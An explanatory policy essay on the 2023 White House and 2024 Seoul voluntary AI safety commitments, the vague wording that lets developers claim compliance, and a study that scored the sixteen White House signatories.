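# Vague voluntary AI commitments and the difficulty of holding developers to them

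## What AI developers promised in 2023 and 2024

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise that an AI developer makes without any legal obligation, and there is no set penalty for breaking it. Governments gathered two large sets of these promises. In July 2023 seven companies made the White House commitments, eight promises to the US government about their AI systems, and nine more companies signed later. In May 2024 sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul.

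Both sets of commitments deal mainly with frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models about as capable as the most advanced existing ones, or more capable. People have argued almost from the start over whether the companies kept their promises. Much of the argument depends on what exactly the companies promised and whom, if anyone, governments had assigned to check.

### The White House commitments

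President Joe Biden announced the first promises on 21 July 2023, alongside executives from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies had spent ten weeks working on them with the White House, as Shivaram reported in *Biden and tech leaders announce commitments to manage artificial intelligence* (2023). In the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, promises 1 and 2 come under the heading of safety, 3 and 4 under security, and 5 to 8 under trust. The companies undertook to:

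1. carry out internal and external red-teaming of their models for misuse, societal risks and national security concerns;
2. work toward sharing information with one another and with governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards;
3. invest in protecting unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal insiders;
4. give outsiders an incentive to find and report vulnerabilities, for example by paying bounties;
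5. develop and deploy ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content is AI-generated, such as watermarks;
6. report publicly what their models can do, where they fall short and what uses are appropriate or inappropriate;
7. prioritise research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy;
8. develop and deploy frontier systems to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

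Red-teaming means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. The companies agreed to closely examine whether a model could help someone build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, how it could help hackers, how it behaved when it had tools or control of physical systems, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased or discriminatory. They also promised to use independent experts for this testing.

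Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it does. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of comments from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Tim Fist described them as a software file holding billions to trillions of numbers. Anyone who copies the file has the model's capabilities. The third promise therefore includes keeping the weights in a secure environment and limiting access to employees who need it for their jobs.

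The public reports in the sixth promise correspond to the industry's model cards or system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The companies promised a report for every significant new public release within scope. Each report was to include the company's safety evaluations, the limitations that affect how people should use the model, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

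Where a promise mentions particular models, its scope is limited to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of July 2023. The text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as the reference points. Fist noted that this left out any system no more capable than GPT-4, but thought seven signatories a meaningful number because they included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems.

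The White House's public summaries were less precise than the commitments themselves. The fifth commitment covers only audio and visual content, but the White House fact sheet referred to letting users know when "content" is AI-generated, and Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) interpreted this as including written text.

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the promises as a "bridge to government action". The administration announced Apple as the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

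In the text of the commitments, the White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The commitments have no expiry date, but the companies intended them to remain in effect only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### The Seoul commitments

In the autumn of 2023, before the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, Britain's technology secretary asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies. All seven did so before the summit opened, according to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a policy paper of February 2024. Britain also set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute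 had no power to order a company to do anything, and the government said it was not a regulator.

The second summit was held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the two host governments published the new commitments and the names of sixteen signatories in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government later added more names to the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which it last updated on 7 February 2025.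 By then there were 20 signatories, including Nvidia, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

The central promise in the Seoul text was that every signatory would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it will assess severe risks and what it will do about them. The rest of the text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), consists of three outcomes and eight numbered paragraphs.

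Five of the eight paragraphs fall under Outcome 1, which is that companies effectively identify, assess and manage risks. Under paragraph I a company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II it sets thresholds (levels of risk or capability at which it must act), explains how it chose them, and monitors how close its models come to them. Under paragraph III it describes the measures that will keep risks within those thresholds, and under paragraph IV it sets out the procedure it will follow if a model reaches one. Under paragraph V it keeps investing in all of this work.

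Paragraph IV also contains the strongest promise in either set. "In the extreme", the companies commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, praised that promise in particular in the British government's announcement.

Outcome 2 is that companies are accountable for developing and deploying their models safely. Its only paragraph, VI, commits them to follow the first five paragraphs and to assign responsibilities and resources internally for doing so. Outcome 3 is appropriate transparency. In paragraph VII, the companies promise to make public how they are carrying out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share fuller details with trusted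 parties such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House promises almost phrase for phrase, so companies such as Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai took on those promises too. The Seoul text also has a wider scope, since it covers models that match the most advanced ones, while the White House text covers only those that surpass the frontier of July 2023.

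The main change at Seoul was that companies promised governments they would write and publish their own policies on AI risk. OpenAI had already adopted such a policy, its Preparedness Framework, in 2023. A company chooses the risks, tests and thresholds in its own policy and can rewrite it later, but it cannot alone change the wording of a government commitment it shares with its competitors.

So a company that ignores its own framework may also be breaking a promise to Britain and South Korea. But the governments let each company decide what its framework would require. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science advanced, provided they published the changes and their reasons. Governments recognized that the sixteen companies might set different thresholds. The Next Web (2024) reported that, the day after the companies signed, a group of countries and the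 European Union agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons.

### Why governments asked for promises

The plainest reason for using voluntary commitments was speed. Members of Congress had drafted several AI bills by July 2023 but passed none, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023) described the promises as an immediate way to address risks ahead of a longer push for legislation. In an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023), White House chief of staff Jeff Zients called the technology "a moving target" and expected to need another round of commitments as it changed.

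Officials also doubted that anyone yet knew what to put in a law. The White House text describes testing models for safety as "an open area of scientific inquiry". Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He also said that nobody should rely on the companies "marking their own homework", and offered the new institute as the answer. At the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, was still arguing for waiting. She said that legislation must not be out of date by the time it appears and that ministers first needed to understand the risks, as Landi reported in *AI safety summits could help shape UK legislation, Technology Secretary says* (2024).

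This argument is stronger for some promises than for others. In 2023 nobody could have written a test that proved a frontier model safe, so a law demanding one would have been either empty or wrong. But a law could require developers to publish a report with each new model, or a safety framework by a deadline, without such a test.

The UK government valued voluntary promises as a way to "test and learn", but it expected that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, and it warned that commercial incentives might not always align with the public good. Axios suggested that the promises could be used to justify delaying tougher legislation, although a White House official told reporters that legislation was still needed. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, objected in NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing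 AI* (2023) that companies with a financial stake were leading the conversation, and the political economist Victor Menaldo thought established firms could shape the rules to suit themselves.

### Who was to enforce them

Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, called the commitments real and concrete. Zients told NPR that the administration would use "every lever" of the federal government to enforce them, but added that it needed legislation. Neither man named a body that would monitor the companies. Axios found no metrics or benchmarks for judging compliance, and the White House could give no timeline for self-reporting or outside checks. Bloomberg Government pointed out that the companies did not need an outside group's approval before releasing a model. They had also promised only to report risks such as bias, not to eliminate them.

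The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to hold companies to their commitments under existing law. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has in the past treated a company's broken public promises as deceptive. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed to this power in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), but noted that the commitments themselves contain no enforcement or compliance mechanism. The agency would still have to show that a company had failed to do something definite. Fist, at CNAS, wanted companies to have ways to prove they had kept their promises, especially in security, where a company can technically do what it promised and still fall far short of doing it well enough.

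The Seoul text has no monitor or penalty either. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto welcomed the room they left for change. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought it was a problem that companies would decide for themselves what was dangerous and what to do about it. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes her call for regulation with "some teeth".

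Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department whether voluntary promises were enough given this, and when it would push for mandatory ones. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" and gave no date.

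## How the wording leaves room to claim compliance

No government appointed anyone to judge compliance, so what a company owes under either set of commitments depends on the words it signed, and those words often leave its obligations largely undefined. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen White House signatories. Two of the researchers judged every company separately and disagreed on about a quarter of their first verdicts. The paper gives ambiguous wording as a main cause.

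Some of the loose phrases reduce what a company has to do, while others let it decide whether it has to do anything.

### What the loose phrases do

Several of the promises are only promises to try. In the White House text of July 2023, companies "work toward" sharing information, "invest in" cybersecurity and "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. Hiring one more security engineer counts as investing in security, so critics can prove a breach of such a promise only if the company did nothing at all.

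The text below a commitment's heading is sometimes firmer than the heading itself. The third commitment's heading is about investing in security, but the paragraph below it contains a definite duty to restrict employees' access to model weights. The second commitment requires companies to set up or join a forum on safety standards, but it doesn't require them to share information about risks, which the forum merely "can facilitate". A company can therefore claim compliance by joining a forum, even if it shares nothing.

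Other phrases name a duty but set no standard for meeting it. The word "robust" appears five times in the July text, describing red-teaming, insider-threat programmes and watermarks, but the White House did not define it. Companies must give "significant attention" to biological, cyber and other risks when they test a model, and keep weights in an "appropriately secure" place. Three years later, on 29 September 2026, six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a new White House accord, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. The accord also promises "robust internal controls", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is one page long and sets no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary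 AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, nevertheless considered it a positive step towards self-regulation.

There is a serious case for leaving standards open. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares a rule that limits motorway speed to 70 miles per hour with a principle that tells people to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers know in advance what the rule allows, and the police can enforce it with a camera. But detailed rules can go out of date and encourage people to follow them without thinking about safety. A principle adapts better, which matters when the regulator does not yet know what behaviour would achieve its aim. Schuett and colleagues think regulators are in this position with much of frontier AI, where many safety practices are new and developers are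 best placed to improve them. They recommend starting mostly with principles and adding more rules over time.

Their argument supports the voluntary commitments less than it might seem to. They want the law to require companies to follow the principles, and they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how companies do so, because they assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. A court can decide what speed was reasonable on a wet night, but nobody has the job of deciding what counts as "robust red-teaming". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same gap in both sets of commitments, finding no forum in which AI companies must justify their safety decisions.

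Deadlines are even rarer. The White House wrote that the companies were making the commitments "immediately", but set no deadline for carrying out any of the eight. Under the watermarking commitment, companies agree to develop a watermarking system, and then to mark audio and images from systems that they introduce after the watermark is ready. With no deadline, a company could keep developing its watermark indefinitely and never have to mark anything. The Seoul commitments contain one clear date, the Paris summit deadline for safety frameworks.

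Some qualifiers also leave the choice to the company. "As appropriate" appears four times in the Seoul text that AGORA reproduces. It applies to assessing risks before and during training, considering the results of internal and outside evaluations, asking home governments about thresholds, and sharing confidential details with them. Paragraph VIII is even looser. Because it includes the words "if at all", a company can comply by announcing that no outsiders take part in its risk assessments. The verbs also differ in strength, since companies "will" assess the risks of their models, but those assessments only "should" take account of outside evaluations.

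Some discretion is sensible here, since a developer making a small change to an old model may have no reason to stop halfway through training and test it for bioweapons risk. But companies added more discretion when they wrote their own frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read twelve of these and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major steps like pausing development. G42, for example, would seek outside expert advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate". A reader who checks a company's policy for the detail missing from the Seoul promise may find the same phrase again.

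Both texts also let companies withhold dangerous information. Under the sixth White House commitment, companies report their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as it is responsible to publish them. Seoul paragraph VII has the same kind of exception, which also covers some commercial secrets. The exception for dangerous information is hard to object to, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone make one. But neither text requires a company to disclose that it has withheld something. If a report doesn't mention biological risks, readers cannot tell whether the company withheld its test results or never ran the tests. A one-line notice that results exist would fix this with almost no risk to security.

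Thresholds matter most because the strongest Seoul promise, not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous, depends on them. The company sets the threshold, tests the model against it, chooses the safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A note at the end of the Seoul text states that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has crossed a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to assess it.

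Stelling and colleagues found that most companies defined their thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" (how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do) without explaining how much uplift was meaningful. xAI showed that companies can use numbers by defining the harm it wanted to prevent as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But these numbers describe a disaster, and a developer needs to know which test result should stop a release before the disaster happens.

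A threshold can also depend on what competitors release. Meta's applied only if a model "would uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a Meta model could fall below the threshold once a rival released an equally dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues report the concern that such terms could lower standards across the whole industry. They also report a reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a company with fixed thresholds could lose out if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

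The last loophole is the Seoul clause that says companies' approaches "may evolve". A company that uses it must publicly explain why, but it is unclear how much the company may change. The clause describes the approaches to meeting the three outcomes as those "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". On a narrow reading, a company may change its methods but must still do what the eight paragraphs require. On a wide reading, the paragraphs are themselves the approaches, so a company could drop even the promise not to deploy a dangerous model if it explained why. The narrow reading is more plausible, because the commitments would bind companies to little if each company could rewrite them. But the wording also allows the wide reading, and companies have since revised their frameworks in ways that make the difference matter.

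### How scope can empty a promise

A company can also keep a promise by having no model that the promise covers. The July 2023 text limits its promises about particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House changed this line when eight more companies signed in September. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models that are more powerful overall than the signatory's own "current most advanced model".

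The probable reason is that new signatories such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce were unlikely to build a general-purpose model stronger than GPT-4 soon, so under the July wording they might never have had a model to test or report on.

Both versions contain the word "current", which could refer to the time when the companies signed or the time when a company releases a new model. In 2023, outside readers took it to mean the time of signing. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the promises to apply to the next generation of models, and CNAS compared future systems with "today's best", GPT-4. The July text supports that reading because it lists GPT-4 and other models of the time as examples. The White House left those examples out in September, so nothing in that version shows which date "current" refers to.

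The difference is large for a company that releases a model just below its rivals' best. Suppose one score could measure a model's overall power, though neither text provides one. When the company signed, the industry's best model scored 60 and the company's best scored 40. Two years later, the rivals' best scores 90 and the company's best scores 75. The company then releases a model that scores 85 and, a few months later, a cheaper one that scores 80.

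| Wording and reading | Score a model must pass | Model at 85 | Later model at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, frontier at signing | Above 60 | In scope | In scope |
| July 2023, frontier at release | Above 90 | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| September 2023, company's best at signing | Above 40 | In scope | In scope |
| September 2023, company's best at release | Above 75, then above 85 | In scope | Out of scope |
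| Seoul, matching the most advanced models | 90 or more | Out of scope, read strictly | Out of scope |

If the frontier in the July text moves over time, a second-place company could release a series of models, each slightly behind the leader, and never owe a safety report. The September wording closes that gap for the company's main releases. It may open another, because it refers to the best model a company has "produced", while the July text refers to released models. On a literal reading, a company could keep its strongest model in-house and release its second-best without the promises applying to it.

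The Seoul commitments have the same weakness as the July commitments, because the frontier that determines which models are covered keeps moving. However, Seoul covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so critics can argue that a model scoring 85 is close enough to one scoring 90 to be covered.

OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model", according to a report carried by AllSides (2025). OpenAI had said it outperformed some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. On one of these, SWE-bench Verified, it scored 21.4 points higher than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. If "frontier" means the frontier as it stood in July 2023, GPT-4.1 was almost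 certainly beyond it and OpenAI owed a public report, but if the frontier moves as newer models appear, OpenAI's answer is a good one.

Nvidia is a more complete case. In August 2025, its staff wrote in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) that the company was not developing any frontier models, though the document explains how it would handle their risks. The Seoul promises about models apply only to frontier models, so by its own account Nvidia had nothing to test under them. It did publish the document and said it could apply the same risk framework to its other advanced models. But Nvidia itself judged whether a model counted as frontier.

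In September, the White House also changed the text so that companies had to examine each type of risk only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", which is reasonable for a firm whose model only makes pictures. Companies would also carry out red-teaming and information sharing consistent with their "contractual obligations". They write many of their own contracts, so a signatory could agree to a confidentiality clause with a customer or a testing firm and then cite it as a reason not to share information. The White House did not explain in the new text whether these changes applied to the seven companies that had signed in July.

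Wang and colleagues agree that a single set of promises was a poor fit for the signatories. A promise of tight security for model weights, for example, means little from a company that hardly develops models. They propose writing separate promises for different kinds of company. The White House did this in its 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties suited to their platforms. Differences between business models are therefore a better reason to write several precise sets of commitments than a single vague one.

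### Four different problems

People tend to call all of this vague. But a clause can fail in at least four ways, and each needs a different repair.

A phrase is vague when it has borderline cases. A company that spends three months with a team of biologists has given "significant attention" to biological risk, and one that types two questions into its chatbot has not. Three days with one consultant is a borderline case. Learning more about those three days would not settle whether they count, because the phrase has no cut-off point. The solution is to set one, such as a minimum list of tests.

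A phrase is ambiguous when it has two separate readings, each of which may be exact. "Current industry frontier" is ambiguous because it could refer to more than one date. The drafters could have removed the ambiguity by specifying which one, and that would have settled most of the dispute about scope, though "overall more powerful" would still be vague.

A commitment that gives a company discretion can leave room to claim compliance even when everyone agrees on what the words mean. Under paragraph I of the Seoul commitments, a company assesses risks during training "as appropriate". If it decides that no assessment is appropriate, critics will struggle to call that a breach, even if they think it was a bad decision. To fix the clause, the drafters would have to give the decision to someone else, or at least require the company to publish its reasons.

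Even a clear commitment can be hard to enforce if outsiders cannot see whether a company has kept it. Under the third White House commitment, a company must set up a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights, and the programme must match the protection the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. That standard is usable, although it requires little of a company that guards its secrets badly. But outsiders cannot see the programme. Wang and colleagues accept that companies may have security reasons for not describing it, and publishing the detection methods would help insiders evade them. Better wording cannot solve this problem, but letting an inspector examine the programme in confidence could.

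The insider-threat clause also disadvantages honest companies. Outsiders cannot distinguish a firm with an excellent programme that it never mentions from a firm with none, so the first firm gets no credit for its work.

### A test for a checkable pledge

A pledge can be checked if it specifies who must do what by when, how the result will be measured, and who will judge it on what evidence. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that each commitment set a specific goal and state what evidence would be enough to show that a company had met it. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing.

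Outsiders can mostly check whether a company has kept the Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework. On the day of the Paris summit, anyone could see whether each signatory had published one, and Stelling and colleagues counted twelve when they later assessed the frameworks. The commitment also describes some of what a framework should contain, starting with thresholds, so readers can check whether those parts are present. But it sets no measure of quality and names no official judge, so a company could publish five pages with little detail on time and claim to have complied.

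White House commitment 6, on public reports, passes in part. It is clear who must publish, and the list of what a report should contain is one of the more precise passages in either text. The evidence is inherently public, unlike that for the other seven commitments. But the duty covers only "significant" releases within scope, and the company decides which releases are significant. Like the other seven, the commitment has no official judge. It also has no deadline, so a company could publish a report two months after millions of people have started using a model and still claim to have complied. Critics later accused Google of that kind of delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

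The wording of commitment 7, "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", specifies little beyond who makes the promise. Empowering a team might mean giving it more staff, a bigger budget, a seat at meetings or a veto over releases. The commitment sets no date or measure, and doesn't require companies to produce evidence. Wang and colleagues had to invent a standard before they could score it. Under their standard, a company had to name such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, but scorers still had to judge what counted as adequate. The same sentence commits companies to "protecting children", which could mean stopping a model from producing abuse material or supervising young children who use a chatbot. Wang and colleagues call commitment 7 the clearest example of vagueness in the text, and doubt that promises this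 general mean much.

### What a stricter clause would cost

The promise about trust and safety teams could pass the test if it read like this:

> By 31 March each year, the company will publish the name of the executive who leads its trust and safety team and the number of full-time staff on that team. Before the company offers any new model to the public, that executive will approve or oppose the release in writing. If the company releases the model despite the executive's opposition, it will publish that fact within 14 days. Each year an outside auditor with access to the release records will publish a finding on whether the company did these things.

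This version has a named person, two deadlines, a count, a written record and a judge. It also limits "empower" to one meaning, a formal say over releases, with publicity if the company ignores it.

The strict version would burden a signatory in several ways, of which the auditor's fee is probably the smallest. Rivals would learn how many people work on safety, and a release might be delayed while the executive decides. A company that overruled the executive would have to announce it just when it wanted good publicity for a new model. Legal risk would also grow. The Federal Trade Commission would find it hard to prove that a company had deceived the public about "generally" empowering a team, but much easier to prove that an executive never signed a form. A company's lawyers might well advise it to sign the loose version and refuse the strict one, and in 2023 the White House needed companies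 to sign.

Some companies' policies already include specific commitments. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic's policy required a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve relevant training and deployment decisions. G42 promised an annual external audit of its compliance with its framework. Naver committed to evaluating its models every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies described their security measures more precisely than their safeguards against misuse, perhaps because security teams can borrow established methods from other industries. Companies seem able to be precise where the practice is mature. Staffing, sign-off and audits are also long established in other industries, so unsettled science is a weak reason for vague commitments in those areas.

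Vague wording is easier to excuse where a precise clause would need a technical measure, because the science is unsettled. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that attempts to get round a model's protections succeed less than 1 percent of the time. The result depends on who makes the attempts and how hard they try, so a company could meet this apparently strict target by using weak attacks. If governments had fixed such a number in 2023, companies might have spent years improving their scores on a test that no longer reflected real attacks.

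The rewritten clause still leaves some room to claim compliance, though less. A company could raise its headcount by moving content moderators into the trust and safety team, or appoint an executive who never objects. The auditor would also check only procedure, as Anthropic's own outside reviews did when they covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor can confirm that an executive approved a model without confirming that the model is safe. If negotiators had to drop something to get the clause signed, they should drop the headcount first because it is the easiest part to inflate. A team of 200 that the company can ignore also has less power than a team of 20 whose leader's objections the company must publish.

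## Scoring companies against the White House commitments

No official body judged whether companies kept their commitments, so outsiders did. Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published the most thorough assessment in October 2025, scoring each of the sixteen signatories out of 30. They first had to decide what each promise required, and some companies' scores depend heavily on those decisions.

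### From eight promises to 480 decisions

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on a phrase in the White House text. They split the commitment on red-teaming into three questions: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the testing covers all five kinds of risk that the White House listed. A company earns one point for each yes.

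They chose yes-or-no questions because narrow questions leave less to a scorer's judgement, though they accept that this loses information. For example, a company that tested for four of the five risks gets the same zero on that question as one that tested for none.

The researchers scored sixteen companies on thirty questions each, making 480 decisions. As evidence, they accepted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, technical reports, policies and blog posts. They collected the main documents by hand, then ran a standard query through Perplexity, an AI search engine, for each question about each company, and read the relevant results. They excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let each company control its score by deciding what to publish. This rule also means that an employee's account of a skipped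 safety test could not have lowered a company's score.

When a question was about a specific model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship at the end of 2024, such as o1 for OpenAI or Llama 3.3 for Meta. Palantir and Scale AI mostly do not build such models, so the researchers scored one of their products instead.

Two of the four researchers scored all 480 pairs separately and gave a source and a quotation for each verdict. The whole team then discussed every disagreement and agreed on a final score. They wrote the detailed criteria during scoring, when disagreements showed that a question needed them. This is a sensible way to make a vague text usable, but they had already seen much of the companies' evidence when they decided what would count as a pass.

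### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), Amazon and Meta (66.7% each), and IBM (53.3%). Apple scored lowest, with four points (13.3%), but it signed only in July 2024 and had about five months to publish anything before the cut-off, while the other companies had at least fifteen.

Wang and colleagues' published paper gives the companies' average score as 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the conference's web page for the paper gives 52%. The 53.3% figure is the best supported, because the individual scores tabulated in the paper's longer version add up to 256 out of 480 points.

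Performance varied more between commitments than the overall average suggests:

| Commitment | Number of indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | 3 | 23% (17% without default points) |
| 4. Outside reporting of vulnerabilities | 2 | 34% |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
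| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Since every indicator is worth one point, public reporting counts for more than three times as much as vulnerability reporting in a company's total. This weighting results from how many separate items the drafters happened to list, not from a decision by the White House. If each commitment counts equally, the average score falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

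Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper again gives two averages, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference matches three points that the researchers gave Palantir by default because, to their knowledge, it was not a frontier developer. With those points, the sixteen companies total 11 out of 48, and ten of them have zero. Without them, the total is 8 and Palantir also has zero, which brings the number of companies at zero to the eleven that the paper reports. The lower average is the better guide, since Palantir had not shown that it protected any weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three each.

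A company can meet the information-sharing commitment by joining a forum, and the results show the weakness of this wording. All sixteen companies earned the point for joining one because they were all in a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only seven belonged to a forum where, as far as the researchers could tell, members shared sensitive information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

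The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The researchers counted membership as evidence on two of the information-sharing questions, which raised members' scores. Without those two questions, members still average about 73% and the rest about 42%, so counting membership explains little of the gap. Companies that signed in July 2023 also did better than those that signed that September, averaging 69.0% against 44.6%. The two comparisons largely overlap, because all six forum members were among the seven companies that signed in July. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%.

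### How vague wording gets into the scores

The two scorers' first verdicts matched on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%), which the researchers call substantial agreement. However, two people answering yes-or-no questions will often agree by chance, and we can estimate how often.

Companies ended up with points on 53.3% of the decisions. Suppose each scorer had awarded points at random at that rate. Both would have said yes about 28% of the time (0.533 × 0.533) and no about 22% of the time (0.467 × 0.467), so they would have agreed on about half of the decisions without reading a single document. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far scorers got from that chance level towards perfect agreement:

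(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The scorers' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect, which statisticians usually call moderate agreement. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both scorers awarded points at the final average rate.

The scorers disagreed on 117 decisions, or about seven per company. They settled all of them through discussion, but another team might have settled some differently. So OpenAI's one-point lead over Anthropic means very little, though no plausible rereading of the commitments would remove OpenAI's 21-point lead over Apple.

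The researchers attribute the disagreements to uneven documentation as well as ambiguous wording. Where the White House text gave little guidance, they generally gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it worked with Thorn, a child safety organisation, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The researchers note, however, that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A scorer who weighed the two against each other might well have given Meta a zero, and the White House text supports either score.

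More specific wording led to stricter scoring. Salesforce reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises but got no point for them because it had not shown that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, the areas named in the commitment. Google tested Gemini for a broad range of dangers but did not get the point for full coverage because the researchers found no evidence that it had tested tool use. These scores follow the text of the commitments, but they mean that a company could get a point for one partnership if the commitment was vague, and no point for nineteen exercises if it was more specific.

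Some points were hard to earn even though the commitment was vague. Eleven companies earned the point for protecting children, but only Google and Inflection earned the one for empowering trust and safety teams. That promise was equally vague, but the researchers set a stricter standard for it. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee but scored zero because the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. The commitments were so unspecific that the researchers had to choose how strict to be, and that choice largely determined the scores.

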